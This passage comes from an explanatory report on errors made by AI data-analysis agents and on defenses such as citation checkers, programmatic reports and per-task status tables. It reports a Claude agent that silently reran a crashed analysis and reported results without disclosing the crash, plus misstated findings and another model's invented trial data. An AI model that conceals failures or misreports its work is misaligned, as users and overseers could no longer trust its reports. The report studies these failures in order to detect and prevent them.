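They also gave three levels of instruction. At the first, the agent received only the data and column descriptions, and proposed two research questions. At the second, it received three outcomes to study, such as the time until an eye reached good vision, then wrote and carried out a statistical plan. At the third, it carried out the researchers' detailed plan. Each combination of mode and instruction level ran three times, for 27 runs in total.

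| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing research questions | 18 questions, rated on average 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a statistical plan | All nine plans chose the right main methods, but some were vague about units or about which variables to leave out |
| Running the analysis | 17 of 18 runs finished, many with the wrong set of eyes or the wrong model formula |
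| Copying results into text | The numbers matched the logs in nearly all runs |
| Interpreting the results | Eight of 17 summaries were satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had serious ones |

The agent did worst in the third stage, though it handled simple estimates well. The median time to each outcome was nearly identical in all 17 finished runs. Most mistakes were in choosing which eyes to include and in the Cox model, which estimates how much a factor speeds up or slows down an outcome. In the reference analysis, an eye that could read five more letters on the eye chart when treatment started reached good vision at a 43% higher rate (a hazard ratio of 1.434).

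The results for this outcome show what the detailed plan changed:

| | Agent wrote the plan | Researchers supplied the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished | 9 of 9, one after a crash | 8 of 9 |
| Runs with the right number of eyes (5,978) | 2 | 7 |
| Runs with a hazard ratio close to the reference | 7 | 4 |

When the agent wrote the plan, seven runs, including all six Chat and Code runs, left out 184 eyes. The researchers traced the mistake in those six to a strict inequality. A filter with "<" instead of "≤", for example, drops every eye exactly on the boundary. Repeating the analysis in the same mode would not have exposed the mistake, because all the repeats made it. Five of the seven hazard ratios counted as close were per letter instead of per five letters (1.075, or about 1.44 over five letters), so a doctor would have to convert them.

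The supplied plan corrected the choice of eyes in all but one finished run but led to a different error. It described how to split each eye's follow-up into intervals and told the agent, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model. The agent split the follow-up as described but included the number of injections in all eight finished runs. This made the hazard ratio 12% to 15% too low in four runs and barely changed it in the other four.

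The agent's good plans did not always lead to good code, even though it wrote both. One of its best plans excluded the number of injections, but the code for that plan included it. The least specific plan, however, led to the right set of eyes.

The agent copied numbers accurately, so its text usually matched what the code had done, even when the code was wrong. One run that followed the supplied plan split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which inflated the model's score for predicting outcomes from 0.749 to 0.867, where 0.5 is chance. In the same run, the agent got another result backward, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. In the other serious case, the agent claimed that one drug was superior on an outcome where the published study had found no difference.

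In one clear case of masking, a script crashed because it treated starting vision as a set of categories, although the agent's plan called for a number. The agent corrected the mistake, reran the analysis and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. Its summary therefore described a different analysis from the one in the script.

The model had information that could have exposed some of these errors. In separate sessions without any files, it recalled the published number of eyes, 5,978, but in analysis runs where its code produced 5,794, it reported that number. It also never tested the Cox model's main assumption, that a factor's effect stays the same over time, though it mentioned the assumption in one run. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The reference analysis violated the assumption too, so even a perfect match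 with it would not prove an analysis sound.

The study used one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Later Claude models may make fewer of these mistakes, and messier data would probably cause more.

### Linking each claim to its code

One defense is to make the agent cite the code behind each statement. DS-STAR+, an extension of *DS-STAR* for open-ended requests, splits the request into specific sub-questions and answers each one with the usual DS-STAR loop. A writer model then writes a draft from the questions and answers, and must cite the sub-question behind each claim. Another model call looks for gaps in the draft and adds sub-questions. A reader who doubts a claim can look up its sub-question and run the code.

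Judge models preferred DS-STAR+'s reports to DeepAnalyze-8B's in over 88% of comparisons, but DeepAnalyze-8B is much smaller than the Gemini 2.5 models behind DS-STAR+. The judges also compared the reports' overall quality, not whether each citation supported its claim. If DS-STAR ran out of rounds on a sub-question, the report may cite an analysis that DS-STAR's verifier never accepted.

Checking citations automatically is harder than it looks. The obvious test is whether the reported number appears anywhere in the agent's output files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, since those numbers do exist. They built a checker, without a language model, that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words in the label,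 the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

Shared words raise the score, and long labels lower it because they would overlap with almost anything. The checker then repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the claim only if *s* is at least 0.12 and the real value scores higher than all ten. For example, one paper reported an accuracy of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. A person confirmed that the number came from the wrong source.

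Of the 85 claims that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and people could trace most of the others. An uncertified number therefore needs a closer look, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, confirmed more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The checker skips whole numbers, so in a data analysis it would ignore counts such as the 5,794 eyes.

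To check claims made in words, Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the record of the run, using their list of common reporting problems. The detector scored 93.06% on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

### Rerunning the final script

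Copying errors disappear if a program puts the numbers into the report. The corrected order-value analysis could end like this:

```python
valid = orders.loc[orders["amount"] != -1, "amount"]
results = {"mean": valid.mean(), "used": len(valid), "total": len(orders)}
report = "Mean order value: {mean:.2f}, from {used} of {total} orders."
print(report.format(**results))
```

This prints "Mean order value: 100.00, from 950 of 1000 orders." The counts show that the analysis left out 50 rows. The agent can still attach the wrong label to a value, so the template needs checking, but it is much shorter than a full report.

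The clean rerun suggested earlier for long sessions can also test a report. In the clinical study, it would probably have exposed the undisclosed rerun, because the original script would have crashed again. It would not have caught the run with 83,088 rows, which would have produced the same wrong result, or MiniMax-M3's invented trial data, which were part of the script. A separate check could flag data that the agent typed into the code instead of loading from a file.

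Rerunning an analysis also requires the random seeds and logs of the original run, which developers often do not publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed systems that automate scientific research and found that developers released the code for 83% of them, but the seeds and execution records for only 38%.

### Reporting unfinished work

An agent needs an acceptable way to report that it has no answer, such as the "cannot be determined" option that helped in the earlier experiment on failed data checks. One status for the whole run is often too coarse, because an agent may finish most of a request and fail at one part. A report can instead give a status for each part, as in this invented example:

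| Request | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refunds | Done | The script removed 214 rows |
| Train a random forest to predict sales | Replaced | Training timed out, so the agent used linear regression |
| Test the model on 2024 sales | Not finished | The 2024 file would not open |
| Compare sales with competitors' | Not answerable | The data cover one company |

The harness can fill in part of the table from its log of crashes and timeouts, so the table doesn't depend entirely on the model's account. The same report can list the analyses that the agent tried and dropped, which readers need in order to judge a significant result. But if "not finished" is too easy to choose, agents may give up on questions they could answer, so developers should track how often agents choose it.

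### Asking the user

Sometimes it is better for an agent to ask the user for a missing detail before reporting a result. In *ConDABench*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues test whether agents do this. They took 1,420 questions from published data analyses, and many of the questions leave out a detail that the answer depends on. One is about how the budgets of low-budget horror films relate to their ratings, but it doesn't define "low-budget". The expected correlation, −0.1259, depends on a limit of $1 million.

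A language model plays the user. It answers the agent's questions using the code that produces the expected answer, but should reveal the limit only if the agent asks. Newer models solved more tasks, but were not necessarily better at those that needed a long exchange. The conversation ends as soon as the agent gives an answer, so the test rewards asking first and gives no credit for stating an assumption and letting the user correct it.

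The expected choices may also differ from the original analyst's, because a program wrote the hidden code and revised it until its output matched the published result. Another limit might have matched as well. Human experts checked 275 tasks and found that 92.73% needed no correction.

*IDA-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent adapts to guidance from a simulated analyst, who gives instructions over several rounds. The instructions are based on the judgments in a public notebook, and some are vague. The agent has to follow them strictly and avoid unnecessary steps. The benchmark does not test whether the agent recognizes when it needs guidance.

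Questions take up the user's time, and a run stalls if nobody replies. An agent should therefore ask only when the data can't settle a point and the choice would change the result. It can often check whether the choice matters by calculating both versions. If revenue is 1.20 million with refunds and 1.19 million without, it can report both figures and carry on, but if the choice changes which product sells best, it should ask.
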